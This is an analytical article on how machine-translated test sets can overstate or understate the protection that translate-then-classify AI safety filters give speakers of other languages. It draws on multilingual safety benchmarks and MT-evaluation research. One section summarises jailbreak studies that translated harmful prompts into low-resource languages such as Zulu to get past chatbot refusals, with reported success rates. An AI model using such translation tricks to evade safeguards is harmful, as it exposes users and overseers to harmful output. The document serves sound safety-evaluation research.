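# Circularity in Evaluating Translation-Based AI Safeguards with Machine-Translated Test Sets

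## How translating safeguards and translated safety tests are built

Companies that run AI chatbots often place a safety filter between the user and the model. Most of the labelled data for training such filters is in English, while users write in hundreds of languages. One remedy is a pivot safeguard, which machine-translates a user's message into English and makes its safety decision on the English text. Harmful prompts in languages such as Khmer or isiZulu are also scarce, so researchers who test these filters machine-translate English ones. The safeguard and the test then both depend on machine translation, sometimes on the same system, and may share its errors and style. If they do, the test is partly circular, and its result can differ from the protection that speakers of the language get.

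*MrGuard* (2025), a paper on a multilingual safety filter, includes a short, harmless Hindi prompt with the English gloss "If you want to make your friend happy by playing a little guitar". Suppose a tester starts with the English sentence, and a translation system puts it into Hindi (the forward translation) for use in a test set. The tester submits the Hindi to a pivot safeguard, which translates it back into English (the back-translation) and passes the English to a guard model, a classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or harmful. The guard model receives something very close to the original sentence and labels it safe.

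A Hindi speaker might instead write the message directly in Hindi, without translating from English. In the Hindi that *MrGuard* prints, the word for "your" is feminine, which shows that the friend is a girl or a woman, but the English gloss omits this. The loss is trivial in a message about a guitar but may matter in a threat or an insult. The speaker may also misspell words, use slang or mix in English. Anyone who relies on a translated test therefore needs to know whether scores on items translated from English predict scores on what speakers write.

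### The pivot safeguard and its alternatives

A pivot safeguard detects the language of a text, translates it into English if necessary, and runs a guard model on the result. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) assigns these three steps to separate modules. Developers pivot to English because it has the thousands of labelled examples a classifier needs, which nobody has collected for most languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxic-comment filters by researchers at Meta, gives this scarcity as the motive for considering translation, and distinguishes "translate-classify" from classifying a text in its original language. A developer who pivots needs one English classifier and one translation system, and can add a language without labelling anything in it.

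The translation step adds a point of failure, because whatever the translator omits, softens or misreads never reaches the guard model. If the translator is a safety-trained language model, it may also refuse to translate a harmful message, a problem the Meta researchers encountered in their own pipelines.

The main alternative is a multilingual guard model that takes the original text as its input, such as the one described in *MrGuard*. Developers still need training examples in each language, and many get them by translating English ones. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, 1.47 million of them machine-translated. *CREST* (2025) translated one English dataset for both training and evaluation. For some languages it used the language model GPT-4o, with instructions not to clean up the text so much that it seemed less harmful.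 A guard trained on translations does not translate live messages, but it has learned to recognize harmful Thai or Hindi from machine-translated examples, so a translated test may still overstate its performance.

### How researchers make the test sets

The cheapest method is raw machine translation. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) collected 29,604 safe and harmful English prompts and translated them all into nine Southeast Asian languages with Google Translate. To limit errors, it relied on using the same system throughout rather than on correction by speakers. It then trained a guard on 5% of the resulting benchmark, SEALSBench, and tested it on 90%, keeping all language versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. This keeps the guard from seeing a test prompt in another language during training, but doesn't prevent it from learning how Google Translate writes Lao, for example.

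Commercial developers work similarly. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, cites the scarcity of good multilingual benchmarks and describes machine-translating a suite of English benchmarks into eight languages.

Testers usually assume that a translated prompt keeps its original label, so the Thai translation of a harmful English prompt is also labeled harmful. Kumar and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to translate their test set, checked this assumption on 50 items per language, drawn from their training and test data. The majority labels for the source and the translation agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual annotators agreed with one another much less (0.46), so the labels were contestable even before translation.

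A more careful method is human translation. For the MultiJail benchmark, described in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. Of these prompts, 300 came from a set published by the AI company Anthropic. A separate group of speakers checked a sample of the translations. This method avoids machine translation, but the test keeps the content of the English prompts because the translators were told to preserve the original meaning.

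Post-edited translation, in which a person corrects machine output, lies between the two. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) used it in *All Languages Matter* to build XSafety from 2,800 prompts in ten languages. Google Translate produced the first version, and professional translators proofread it twice, changing 15.5% in the first round and 3.4% in the second. If those rates count sentences, at least four in five kept Google Translate's exact wording. XSafety's source is also unusual, because 13 of its 14 categories come from a Chinese dataset and their English version is itself a translation.

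A localized prompt also has its names, places or institutions replaced with local ones. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes how CultureGuard's makers used a language model to do this, for instance by substituting India's Aadhaar identity number for the American Social Security number, and then machine-translated the result. The prompts were still based on a Western list of harms.

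Natively written prompts have no English source. Mustafa and Wu's examples are AraSafe, which has 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, and BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on matters such as etiquette during power cuts. Such datasets are slow and expensive to build, and they have their own biases. About two-thirds of AraSafe's contributors, for example, came from Egypt.

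How common each method is depends somewhat on how one counts. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and call translation from English the dominant way of producing data. By their classification, speakers wrote all of the data in 8 of the 37, two consist entirely of translations from English, two are entirely synthetic, and the remaining 25 are hybrids. Up to 27 of the 37 may therefore contain translated English prompts, but the hybrid category is too broad to show how much of each benchmark is translated. For example, every non-English prompt in MultiJail is a translation, yet the review gives it the middle score for native data, the one for hybrids. When a second rater scored a sample of the benchmarks, agreement on this scale was poor (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance), and the reviewers afterwards sharpened the definitions. A firmer figure is that only 7 of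 the 27 safety benchmarks received the top score, for substantially native data.

### Translationese

Even an accurate translation differs from text originally written in the same language. Linguists call the features that set it apart translationese. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured several of them, including variety of vocabulary (the number of different words divided by the total), sentence length, and the frequency of function words (grammatical words such as "the" or "of"). In German, *auch* ("also") is rarer in translations than in original text, and *äußerst* ("extremely") is more common. Such differences in frequency are hard to notice, and the native speakers who annotated sentences for the study mostly pointed to odd words or combinations instead.

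A statistical classifier can easily detect the differences. Valentini and colleagues trained theirs only on human translations, and it separated translated from original German with 99.79% accuracy. The English version also recognised about 90% of machine-translated passages, so human and machine translation evidently leave overlapping marks. Earlier research that they cite found such marks in post-edited text too, so both MultiJail and XSafety probably contain them. Synthetic prompts may also contain them, since the German classifier labelled as translated 60.2% of the passages that Google's Gemini model had written directly in German.

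These figures need some caution because they come from European Parliament speeches, in passages of about 2,000 tokens (roughly, words). A test prompt is often a single sentence, which offers far less evidence of its origin. Accuracy for Spanish also fell from 99.81% to 88.52% on a more strictly filtered collection of the same speeches.

### How studies keep score

For a chatbot, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers with harmful help. Deng and colleagues call their version the unsafe rate. For a guard model, researchers count what share of the harmful prompts it catches (recall, or "defense success rate" in Shan and Yang's paper) and what share of its alarms are correct (precision). The F1 score combines the two:

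F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a guard that flags 90 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones has a recall of 0.90, a precision of 90/120 = 0.75 and an F1 of about 0.82. On SEALSBench, the guard that Shan and Yang had trained on part of the same translated data reached an F1 of 98% and caught 97% of harmful prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which did not have that training, caught about half of them.

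All these scores depend on the threshold at which a guard's output counts as an alarm. Two other measures, AUC and AUPRC, cover every threshold. AUC, the measure used in *Translate, then Detect*, is the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Higher is better for both. A guard that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items in the test, so AUPRC values are not directly comparable between tests where that share differs.

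BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, rates the overlap between two texts by the runs of words that match exactly, here on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) used Google Translate to translate English prompts into other languages and back, then computed BLEU between the originals and the back-translations. Average scores ranged from 0.48 for isiXhosa to 0.67 for Afrikaans. Marx and Dunaiski then kept only the prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above the average on BLEU and two similar measures, which left 47 from MultiJail. This is a reasonable quality check, but it selects the prompts that Google Translate can best turn back into their English source. Those prompts would therefore be the easiest for a pivot safeguard that also used Google Translate.

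### Translated prompts as attacks

Much of the interest in translated prompts dates from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, in which Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used them to attack what was then OpenAI's leading model. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages and to turn GPT-4's answers back into English, where human annotators judged them. The attack success rate was below 1% in English and 53% in Zulu. The 79% figure that later papers repeat counts an instruction as a success if it worked in any of four low-resource languages, which have little digital text and usually weaker machine translation.

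Translating the answers also became common practice. Deng and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, put non-English answers through Google Translate before judging them. Deng and colleagues argued that judging safety does not require high-quality translation, and found close agreement between human raters and GPT-4 as a judge (a kappa of 0.86). But the raters and GPT-4 worked from the same English translations, so their agreement does not show whether those translations were accurate.

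Later models resist plain translated prompts far better. Marx and Dunaiski tested commercial models with their filtered MultiJail prompts in four African languages, and only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, peaking at 17.4% in isiZulu. However, they overstate the improvement since 2023. They cite a rate of 83.49% for Kiswahili from Deng and colleagues, which can only come from the condition that added an English jailbreak instruction to each prompt. Without that instruction, the same model averaged 14.92% across three low-resource languages. GPT-4's 53% in Zulu is a fairer baseline, although the prompts were different.

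In the 2023 attack, about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were too unclear to count as either help or refusal. Yong and colleagues did not establish whether mistranslated prompts or the model's weak command of the languages caused this. They encouraged further studies using human translations or prompts from people who speak the languages.

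## How shared translation can raise or lower a safeguard's score

Let F be the forward translation of a harmful English prompt *x* into Thai, B a pivot safeguard's back-translation into English, and C its guard model. A translated test measures C(B(F(*x*))). Thai speakers' protection depends on C(B(*y*)), where *y* is a harmful prompt that a Thai speaker wrote with no English source.

### Splitting the gap

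F(*x*) and *y* differ both in wording and in subject. To separate the two, imagine a Thai speaker who wants exactly what *x* asks for and puts the request in their own words. Call the result h(*x*), and let S stand for the share of a set of harmful prompts that the safeguard flags. Then

S(F(*x*)) − S(*y*) = [S(F(*x*)) − S(h(*x*))] + [S(h(*x*)) − S(*y*)]

The first bracket is the shared-translation effect, which compares machine-translated requests with the same requests worded by speakers. The second is the content effect, which compares two sets of different requests, both worded by speakers. A positive value in either bracket means the translated test overstates protection.

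The equation follows from arithmetic alone, but h(*x*) is hard to obtain. A bilingual person who sees the English prompt will translate it, and the result will have translationese of its own. A tester could come closer to h(*x*) by explaining the aim of the request in Thai and letting several speakers phrase it. A study that compares translated prompts only with prompts that speakers invented measures the sum of the two effects, which may have opposite signs.

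The content effect can make the test overstate or understate how much the safeguard catches. Speakers may name local groups, politicians or drugs that rarely occur in the guard's English training data, and the safeguard would then catch less in real use than in the test. But researchers sometimes select English test prompts for their difficulty, and an ordinary threat may be blunter and easier to catch. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) raises a similar problem for translated benchmarks in general, whose scores may reflect language, knowledge or locality.

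### How a translated test can overstate protection

An error in F does not lower the score if B reverses it. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), a study of translated machinery manuals, describes a case from early research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. This can easily happen when both translations are literal. F replaces each English word with a dictionary equivalent, which produces a phrase that means nothing to a speaker of the target language, and B turns each word back into the original English. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) accept that they cannot rule out such compensating errors in *M-GATE*, a benchmark that scores language models on round trips from English.

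B can also repair an error by using the usual English wording instead of translating the foreign text faithfully. Oksanen tested this by planting errors in translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages (for example, weakening "must" to "should"), then having a small language model translate them into English. Excluding one error type that was hard to score, 87% of the planted errors were still visible in the English. After Oksanen fine-tuned the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the figure fell to 67%. For weakened obligations, it fell from 94% to 30%, mostly because the model restored the original "must". Standard measures of translation quality rose at the same time.

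Oksanen attributes this to English manuals often using "must" where the other language uses an imperative or an infinitive, so the model learned to supply "must" regardless of the source wording. Memorization of particular sentences also contributed, since the model hid more errors in text close to its training data. Yet even in new text, the share of weakened obligations that remained visible dropped from 94% to 42%. A developer who fine-tunes a back-translator on English safety prompts and their translations might get a similar result, with B restoring what harmful English prompts usually say. This is an inference from a study of manuals and a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which doesn't justify applying the same percentages to safety prompts.

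General-purpose translators seem to repair fewer errors. In *AskQE* (2025), a study of how to detect translation errors, GPT-4 judged that 87% to 90% of planted errors were still identifiable after back-translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found by inspection that stronger language models, when told to translate faithfully, often keep an awkward or overly literal phrase rather than correct it. These results are good evidence against wholesale repair by current systems, but weaker evidence against cancellation, because a faithful translator given a word-for-word rendering of an English idiom may translate it back into the original idiom.

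A machine-translated test set can also overstate a safeguard's performance because it leaves out some of the ways people write. Translation systems normally produce standard written language, while speakers also use slang or dialect, write in Latin letters when their language has its own script, or mix two languages in one sentence. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) summarizes earlier research finding that translated text tends to be simpler, less ambiguous and more conventional in its grammar. Such text is easier to translate, and *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) found that using it as test input inflates the scores of translation systems.

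Slang is hard to translate even for recent models. Skorobogat and colleagues translated English passages through chains of four languages and back into English, then counted the results that passed a common quality threshold. The tested models had an average pass rate of 52.6% overall but only 30.8% on informal passages. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 87.2% overall and 80.3% on informal passages. These passages began as English slang and went through several translations, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a single translation of Thai slang into English fails. But they suggest that a test without informal text omits some of the hardest cases.

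Third, the English that comes back from a translated prompt may resemble the guard's training data. If the round trip returns *x* almost word for word, C receives the kind of English it was trained on, and perhaps a prompt from its training set. The English translation of a Thai speaker's own prompt is likely to resemble that data less. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, showed that such differences can matter. They trained English classifiers to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When they replaced the original training text with a round-trip translation, accuracy on test items machine-translated into English rose by 4.6 points on average.

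However, those test items were originally written in English, so a round trip evidently does not fully restore the original style. For Spanish, the gain was 2.8 points on items of English origin and 1.5 points on items that Spanish speakers wrote, the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliar English were mainly a problem for natively written text. The two sets differ in other ways, and much of the effect came from translating the paired sentences separately, which doesn't apply to a single prompt. Resemblance to training data therefore has the least support of the three routes to overstatement, except when *x* itself was in the training set.

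An invented example shows how large the effect of missing slang could be. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 200 depend on slang when speakers word them. The guard catches 95% of the prompts that keep their meaning when translated into English and 30% of those that are garbled. The 800 prompts without slang always keep their meaning. The slang prompts keep theirs 90% of the time in the translated set, where F has put them into standard language, and 40% of the time in the speakers' own wording.

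| Invented example 1 | Translated set | Speakers' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts that arrive intact | 800 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Slang prompts that arrive intact | 180 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Intact prompts caught (95%) | 931 | 836 |
| Garbled prompts caught (30%) | 6 | 36 |
| All prompts caught | 937 (93.7%) | 872 (87.2%) |

The translated test overstates recall by 6.5 points. The safeguard misses 128 harmful prompts in the speakers' wording, about twice the 63 it misses in the translated test. On the slang requests alone, recall is 56% in the speakers' wording and 88.5% in the translated test.

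The calculation has a general form. If a share *p* of prompts arrives intact, and the guard catches a share *i* of intact prompts and *g* of garbled ones, its recall is *g* + *p*(*i* − *g*). For the same requests, the shared-translation effect is then

(*p* for translated prompts − *p* for speakers' wording) × (*i* − *g*)

In the example, this is (0.98 − 0.88) × 0.65 = 0.065. As long as the guard does better on intact text, its sign depends only on which set translation leaves more intact.

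### How a translated test can understate protection

A translated item is translated twice before it reaches the guard, while a speaker's prompt is translated only once. If F garbles a request that a speaker would have written clearly, B receives text that hardly anyone would type, and the guard may miss the request. That miss lowers the safeguard's score even though the tester's translator made the error.

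The risk is greatest in low-resource languages, which systems often translate into less well than they translate out of. Frontull and Moser (2024), in *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, studied Ladin, a minority language of about 30,000 speakers in northern Italy. On one legal document, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.8 BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 100) from Ladin into Italian but only 5.5 from Italian into Ladin. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide probably reflects a weakness in writing Ladin. If a tester had used that model to build a Ladin safety test, the test would mostly have measured how well the model writes Ladin.

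Newer models have improved, though unevenly. Burkert and colleagues found that round-trip quality in 2026 still correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of a large web archive. When Skorobogat and colleagues chained translations through African and South American languages, Gemini 3 Flash passed the quality threshold 59.2% of the time and the next-best model 32.0%.

A garbled translation can still read fluently. Burkert and colleagues looked for sentences whose meaning current models still fail to preserve in a round trip, and found that numbers, idioms and conditionals mostly survived. The models most consistently lost track of who did what, so that "she dismissed his concerns" returned as "the concerns were dismissed". To judge a threat or a harassing message, a guard may need the text to show who is acting and who the target is. A natively written prompt can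 lose this detail too, but it is translated only once, while a machine-translated test prompt is translated twice.

In a second invented example, F garbles 30% of all items and B passes on the other 70% intact. When speakers word the requests themselves, B garbles 15% of them. With the same guard as before, recall is 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 30% = 75.5% on the translated test and 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 30% = 85.25% on the speakers' wording, so the test understates protection by almost ten percentage points.

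Both effects can occur in one test and cancel out. Suppose that in the first example F also garbled 100 of the 800 plain prompts. The translated set would then have 880 intact prompts, the same number as the set in the speakers' own wording, and both would score 87.2%, although recall on slang would still be 32.5 points too high. Scoring formal and informal prompts separately can reveal this error.

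### Translations that lose the harm

Unlike in the cases so far, F sometimes removes the harm from a request altogether, for example by translating an ambiguous word in its innocent sense. F(*x*) is then a harmless or meaningless sentence that still has the "harmful" label given to *x*. It should not count toward recall, and its effect on the score depends on what B does with it.

If B translates the harmless sentence faithfully, the guard correctly labels it safe, but the tester records a miss, which lowers the safeguard's score. If B restores the harmful English, the guard flags it and the tester records a success, which may raise the score even though no Thai speaker would find the sentence harmful. The wrong label also distorts comparisons with guards that take the Thai text as input. Such a guard cannot recover the English source, so its correct decision on the harmless Thai counts as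 a miss.

The reverse happens when F turns a harmless prompt into a harmful or offensive one. A guard that correctly flags the translated text is then scored as raising a false alarm.

Back-translation is a poor check for these items because, when the back-translator restores the original harm, it both distorts the score and makes the mistranslation hard to see by comparing the two English texts. A back-translation filter such as Marx and Dunaiski's therefore keeps these items. The direct solution is for speakers of the target language to label F(*x*) without seeing *x*, and for the tester to remove or relabel items where their label differs from the label of *x*. Kumar and colleagues found close agreement between source and translation labels, which suggests that such items can be rare, but this does not settle how often speakers would find them in safety prompts.

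### False alarms on harmless prompts

The same reasoning applies to the false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that the guard wrongly flags. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the guard flags 5% of harmless prompts that arrive intact and 15% of those that arrive garbled. If harmless prompts survive translation as often as the harmful ones did in the first example (98% in the translated set, 88% in the speakers' wording), the false alarm rate is 5.2% in the test and 6.2% in use. With the second example's rates of 70% and 85%, it is 8% in the test and 6.5% in use. Translation that damages prompts can thus make a safeguard look worse on both recall and false alarms. Garbling could instead lower false alarms if it obscures words that would have triggered the guard.

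Translation can also change what harmless prompts test. Testers like to include ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. These depend on English words with two meanings. F has to translate one meaning, and the Thai verb for ending a program may have no violent sense at all. Burkert and colleagues left intentionally ambiguous sentences and English wordplay out of their benchmark because a round trip cannot preserve them. Thai also has its own joking exaggerations and terms of abuse between friends, which a literal translation may turn into threats or insults. A translated set contains these only where they happen to match English ones.

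This can matter even to a developer who only cares about recall, because the developer chooses the guard's alarm threshold. If translated harmless prompts are unusually easy to classify, the developer can set a low threshold, catch more harmful prompts and still report few false alarms. In real use, the same threshold would produce more false alarms, and raising it to reduce them would lower recall below the reported figure. AUPRC has the same problem because it also depends on how well the guard separates these particular harmful and harmless prompts.

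### Degrees of dependence

How much B can undo depends on how closely it is related to F. The two are most closely related when one system translates in both directions, as when the tester and the safeguard both use Google Translate. That system may pair an English word with the same unusual Thai word in both directions.

Frontull and Moser's experiment with Ladin gives some idea of the size of the effect. They used three translation models that scored about equally on ordinary tests but were trained on synthetic data from different sources: a neural translation system, a rule-based one and GPT-3.5. They translated 10,000 Italian sentences into Ladin and back. When the model trained on the neural system's output did both translations, the result scored 64.2 BLEU against the original Italian. When another model translated its Ladin back, the score was 59.5 or 47.2, depending on the model.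 The model trained on GPT-3.5's output scored 65.7 when it did both translations and 57.0 or 47.0 when paired with another model.

The model from the rule-based line was an exception. Its Ladin text scored 68.5 when the same model translated it back, and 68.4 or 67.4 when the others did. So a different back-translator does not always make a test harder, since some systems write text that any translator can translate back. All these scores are high partly because the sentences were also in the models' training data. The scores measure overlap of wording, and a guard may catch a paraphrase as easily as the original.

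Language models also have an advantage in translating text they composed themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four low-resource languages and translate one another's texts into English. On an independent quality measure, each model ranked higher on its own texts than on those of the other two, by 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank on average. This was partly because some of the texts were repetitive or malformed, and a model translated its own malformed text better than the other models did. Because the models composed the texts without an English source, the experiment supports the idea that a system handles its own output well, but is not evidence that it reverses its own mistranslations.

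The next degree of sharing is a back-translator trained on the forward system's output. Developers often enlarge their training data by machine-translating ordinary English text into Thai, then train a system to recover the English, which teaches it to undo F. If the English text consists of safety prompts, this system could undo more than a general system working in both directions, so the order of these two degrees isn't fixed. Frontull and Moser's models combine both, because each was trained on translations by its own predecessor.

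Using separate translation systems reduces the dependence but rarely removes it. Two companies may train on the same public collections of translated text and pick up the same literal renderings. Frontull and Moser's three models shared a starting model and 18,139 human-translated sentence pairs, so even the scores for mixed pairs probably include some dependence. A tester who switches from Google Translate to another provider removes only the effects specific to Google's system.

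Post-editing removes the errors that a corrector notices but leaves most of the machine's wording in place, as it did in XSafety. Human translation removes F entirely, but translators still follow the English sentence and are likely to write complete sentences in standard language where a speaker might not. Scores on natively written prompts are free of the shared-translation effect. They can still fail to represent ordinary users if, for example, the contributors are mostly students or write more carefully than they would to a chatbot.

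### A difference-in-differences test

Most testers will not have h(*x*), only a translated set and a natively written one. They can still learn something by adding a guard that takes the Thai text as its input and never translates it. Let P be the pivot safeguard's score and N the score of this other guard. The test compares how much each changes between the two sets:

D = [P(translated) − P(native)] − [N(translated) − N(native)]

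Economists call this a difference in differences. Suppose the pivot safeguard scores 93.7% and 87.2%, as in the first example, and the other guard scores a hypothetical 90% and 87%. The changes are 6.5 and 3.0 points, so D is 3.5 points. The tester would provisionally attribute 3.0 points of the pivot safeguard's change to differences that affect any guard and the other 3.5 to the pivot's reliance on translation.

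What D measures becomes clearer if each change is split into its shared-translation effect T and its content effect K. The pivot's change is T(P) + K(P), the other guard's change is T(N) + K(N), and therefore

D = [T(P) − T(N)] + [K(P) − K(N)]

D equals the pivot's shared-translation effect only if both guards have the same content effect and the guard that does not translate has no shared-translation effect.

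It is doubtful that content effects are equal for both safeguards. A guard trained on Thai posts may recognize a local slur that an English guard has never encountered in any translation. The pivot safeguard would then lose more on native prompts for reasons unrelated to the test's origin, and D would be too large. The best remedy is to collect h(*x*) for at least part of the test, so that the requests are identical and the content effects drop out.

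The other condition fails when the comparison guard was trained on machine-translated examples, as PolyGuard and CREST were. *Gold vs. Translation* cites evidence that models trained on translated data adapt to its artifacts and score too high on benchmarks that share them. Such a guard would also score lower on native prompts, making D too small. Slang that neither guard can handle also makes D too small. If garbling by F lowers both guards' scores by ten points, D is zero even though the translated test understates the protection that both provide. A D of zero therefore shows only that translation changed the two scores equally, not that the translated score is accurate.

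The tester should first correct wrong labels, because they can raise D. If F removes the harm from a prompt and B restores it, but the prompt is still labelled harmful, the pivot safeguard is credited with a success and the comparison guard is charged with a miss, both on the translated set only. The tester should also fix both guards' thresholds in advance and choose guards with similar scores, because the same change in percentage points can have different effects on the number of missed prompts. A fall from 98% to 94% triples that number, while a fall from 60% to 56% increases it by a tenth.

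Finally, D combines four measured scores, so it has the sampling error of all four. With 1,000 harmful prompts in each set and scores near 90%, its standard error is about 1.9 points if the four scores are independent. That gives a 95% interval of roughly ±3.7 points, so the 3.5 points in the example would not be distinguishable from zero. The true standard error is usually smaller because both guards label the same prompts and tend to miss some of the same ones. The tester can estimate it by resampling prompts together with both guards' decisions. Even so, a test with a few hundred prompts per language could detect only a large effect.

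## Evidence from machine translation and other language tasks

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have known since at least 2005 that comparing a text with its round-trip translation can be misleading. Later work on text classification and exam questions found related problems. None of these experiments involves harmful prompts, but several record each sentence's original language or keep the content fixed while the wording changes, which makes the effect of translation easier to isolate.

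### Source text that is already a translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a news translation competition. To save money, its organizers commonly built one test set for both directions of a language pair. The 2017 set for Chinese and English had 1,000 sentences from Chinese news, which people translated into English, and 1,001 from English news, which people translated into Chinese. So about half the Chinese sentences given to a Chinese-to-English system had been translated from English. The same is true of prompts translated from English to test a pivot safeguard, except that a machine usually translated them.

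In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated this test set as well as people did. As *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* recounts, Toral and colleagues then examined the two halves separately and found that a human translation beat the system on sentences of Chinese origin, while the two did not differ significantly on sentences of English origin. Graham and colleagues later split Hassan's own ratings the same way. On sentences of Chinese origin, the human translation averaged 67.1 points out of 100 and the best version of the system 64.8. On sentences of English origin, the best version of the system led 73.8 to 70.0. Each half contained only about 90 distinct sentences, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the near-tie on the full set (69.0 to 68.5) clearly combined two different results.

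*The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* extended the comparison to 17 translation directions across the 2016, 2017 and 2018 competitions. Human raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how well it expressed the meaning of a reference translation. The best system in each direction scored higher on the translated half than on the original half, although for Russian into English in 2018 the difference was only a tenth of a point. The largest difference was for English into Turkish in 2017, where the best system scored 40.0 on sentences originally written in English and 65.2 on those originally written in Turkish.

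Graham and colleagues compared all the competing systems from 2017 and 2018. In each of 16 translation directions, more than nine in ten systems scored higher on the translated half. The average advantage ranged from 1.65 points for Russian into English to 18.04 for English into Latvian. Differences between strict and lenient raters cannot explain this, because each rater saw nearly equal amounts of the two halves.

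The two halves contain different news stories. Graham and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the competition picks articles at random, but the original half always comes from the source language's own press, which may mention more local people and institutions that a translation system handles badly. The measured advantage may therefore reflect differences in content as well as translated wording, and the two effects would probably work in the same direction.

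The direction of translation also matters when applying these figures to safeguards. A pivot safeguard translates into English, and the average advantage in those eight directions was between 1.65 and 7.73 points. The larger figures, from 6.21 to 18.04, come from systems that translated out of English. In the Latvian case, for example, the system received English that people had translated from Latvian. A pivot safeguard never translates out of English, so the 18-point gap is weak evidence of how well it protects.

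#### Weaker translation, larger effect

Speakers of low-resource languages have the most to lose if translated tests overrate weak translation systems. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* looked for this pattern in the 2018 results. For the best system in each translation direction, it correlated the score on original text with how much higher the score was on the whole test set. The gap tended to be larger where the score on original text was lower, and the correlation was strong (above 0.75 in absolute value). How closely the two languages were related had no significant effect on the gap.

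Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself. The score on original text is used to compute both the overall score and the loss, so a low score on that half by chance lowers the first and raises the second. The correlation is also weaker among the seven directions into English. The best German system had one of the highest overall scores (79.9) but lost 3.8 points on original text, nearly as much as the best Estonian system, which scored 73.3 overall and lost 4.0. The best Czech system had the lowest overall score of the seven (71.8) but lost only 1.6. The effect plausibly grows as translation gets weaker, but these results are weak evidence that this holds for languages such as isiZulu or Lao, which the competition did not cover in those years.

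#### Rankings and automatic scores

A company choosing between two safeguards may care more about which one scores higher than about their exact scores. In the translation competition, the systems ranked in mostly the same order on both halves, and human ratings on the two halves usually correlated above 0.9 across systems. The lowest correlation Graham and colleagues found was 0.703, for Turkish into English in 2018.

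Some individual systems were exceptions. PROMT's rule-based Russian system ranked fifth on the full 2016 test set but tied for first on original Russian. Its score rose on original text, whereas most systems' scores fell. A translated test set can therefore disadvantage a system that works differently from its competitors. The same problem could affect comparisons between pivot safeguards and guards that take the original text as input, because they also work very differently.

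Automatic scores were less consistent. For English into German, systems scored 6.34 BLEU points lower on the translated half, although human raters scored them 6.53 points higher there. For German into English, BLEU was 10.03 points higher on the translated half. The BLEU figures cover two more years of the competition than the human ratings, and Graham and colleagues could not fully explain the mismatch. Sentences translated from English were usually longer than sentences first written in the other language, but they ruled out length as the whole cause. BLEU scores from two different sets of sentences are therefore poor evidence of which set a system translates better.

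Graham and colleagues recommended leaving translated source text out of future tests. Artetxe and colleagues summarize a 2020 study in which Edunov and colleagues added training pairs made by machine-translating target-language text into the source language. The extra pairs raised BLEU considerably on test sentences whose source side was a translation, but less on original source text. Similarly, if a safeguard's back-translator was trained on text machine-translated from English, its translation scores on a translated safety test could overstate how well it translates what speakers write.

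### Round trips

People who cannot read a language often check a translation by sending it back through the translator. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether the quality of the round trip indicates the quality of the forward translation. Five free web translators each translated four texts of about 100 sentences, then translated their own output back. Two texts came from French tourism sites and two from European Parliament debates. Somers scored the forward translations against human ones and the round trips against the original texts.

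Across the 20 pairs of scores, the correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was −0.04, effectively zero. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth of five on the round trip. Another measure of word overlap gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered too low for choosing a translator.

The round trip often scored higher than the forward translation, especially when the forward translation was poor. Somers attributes this to the word-for-word translation that the systems fell back on when they could not analyse a sentence. After a round trip through German, one sentence about a Russian court case began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". It contained about two thirds of the original words and scored 0.59 on BLEU.

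In a safety filter, a guard model that relies on a few alarming words may flag even scrambled English of this kind. The translated test would then record a success for a prompt whose foreign-language version no speaker would understand. A guard model that depends on the sentence making sense would miss the same prompt, and the test would understate its protection.

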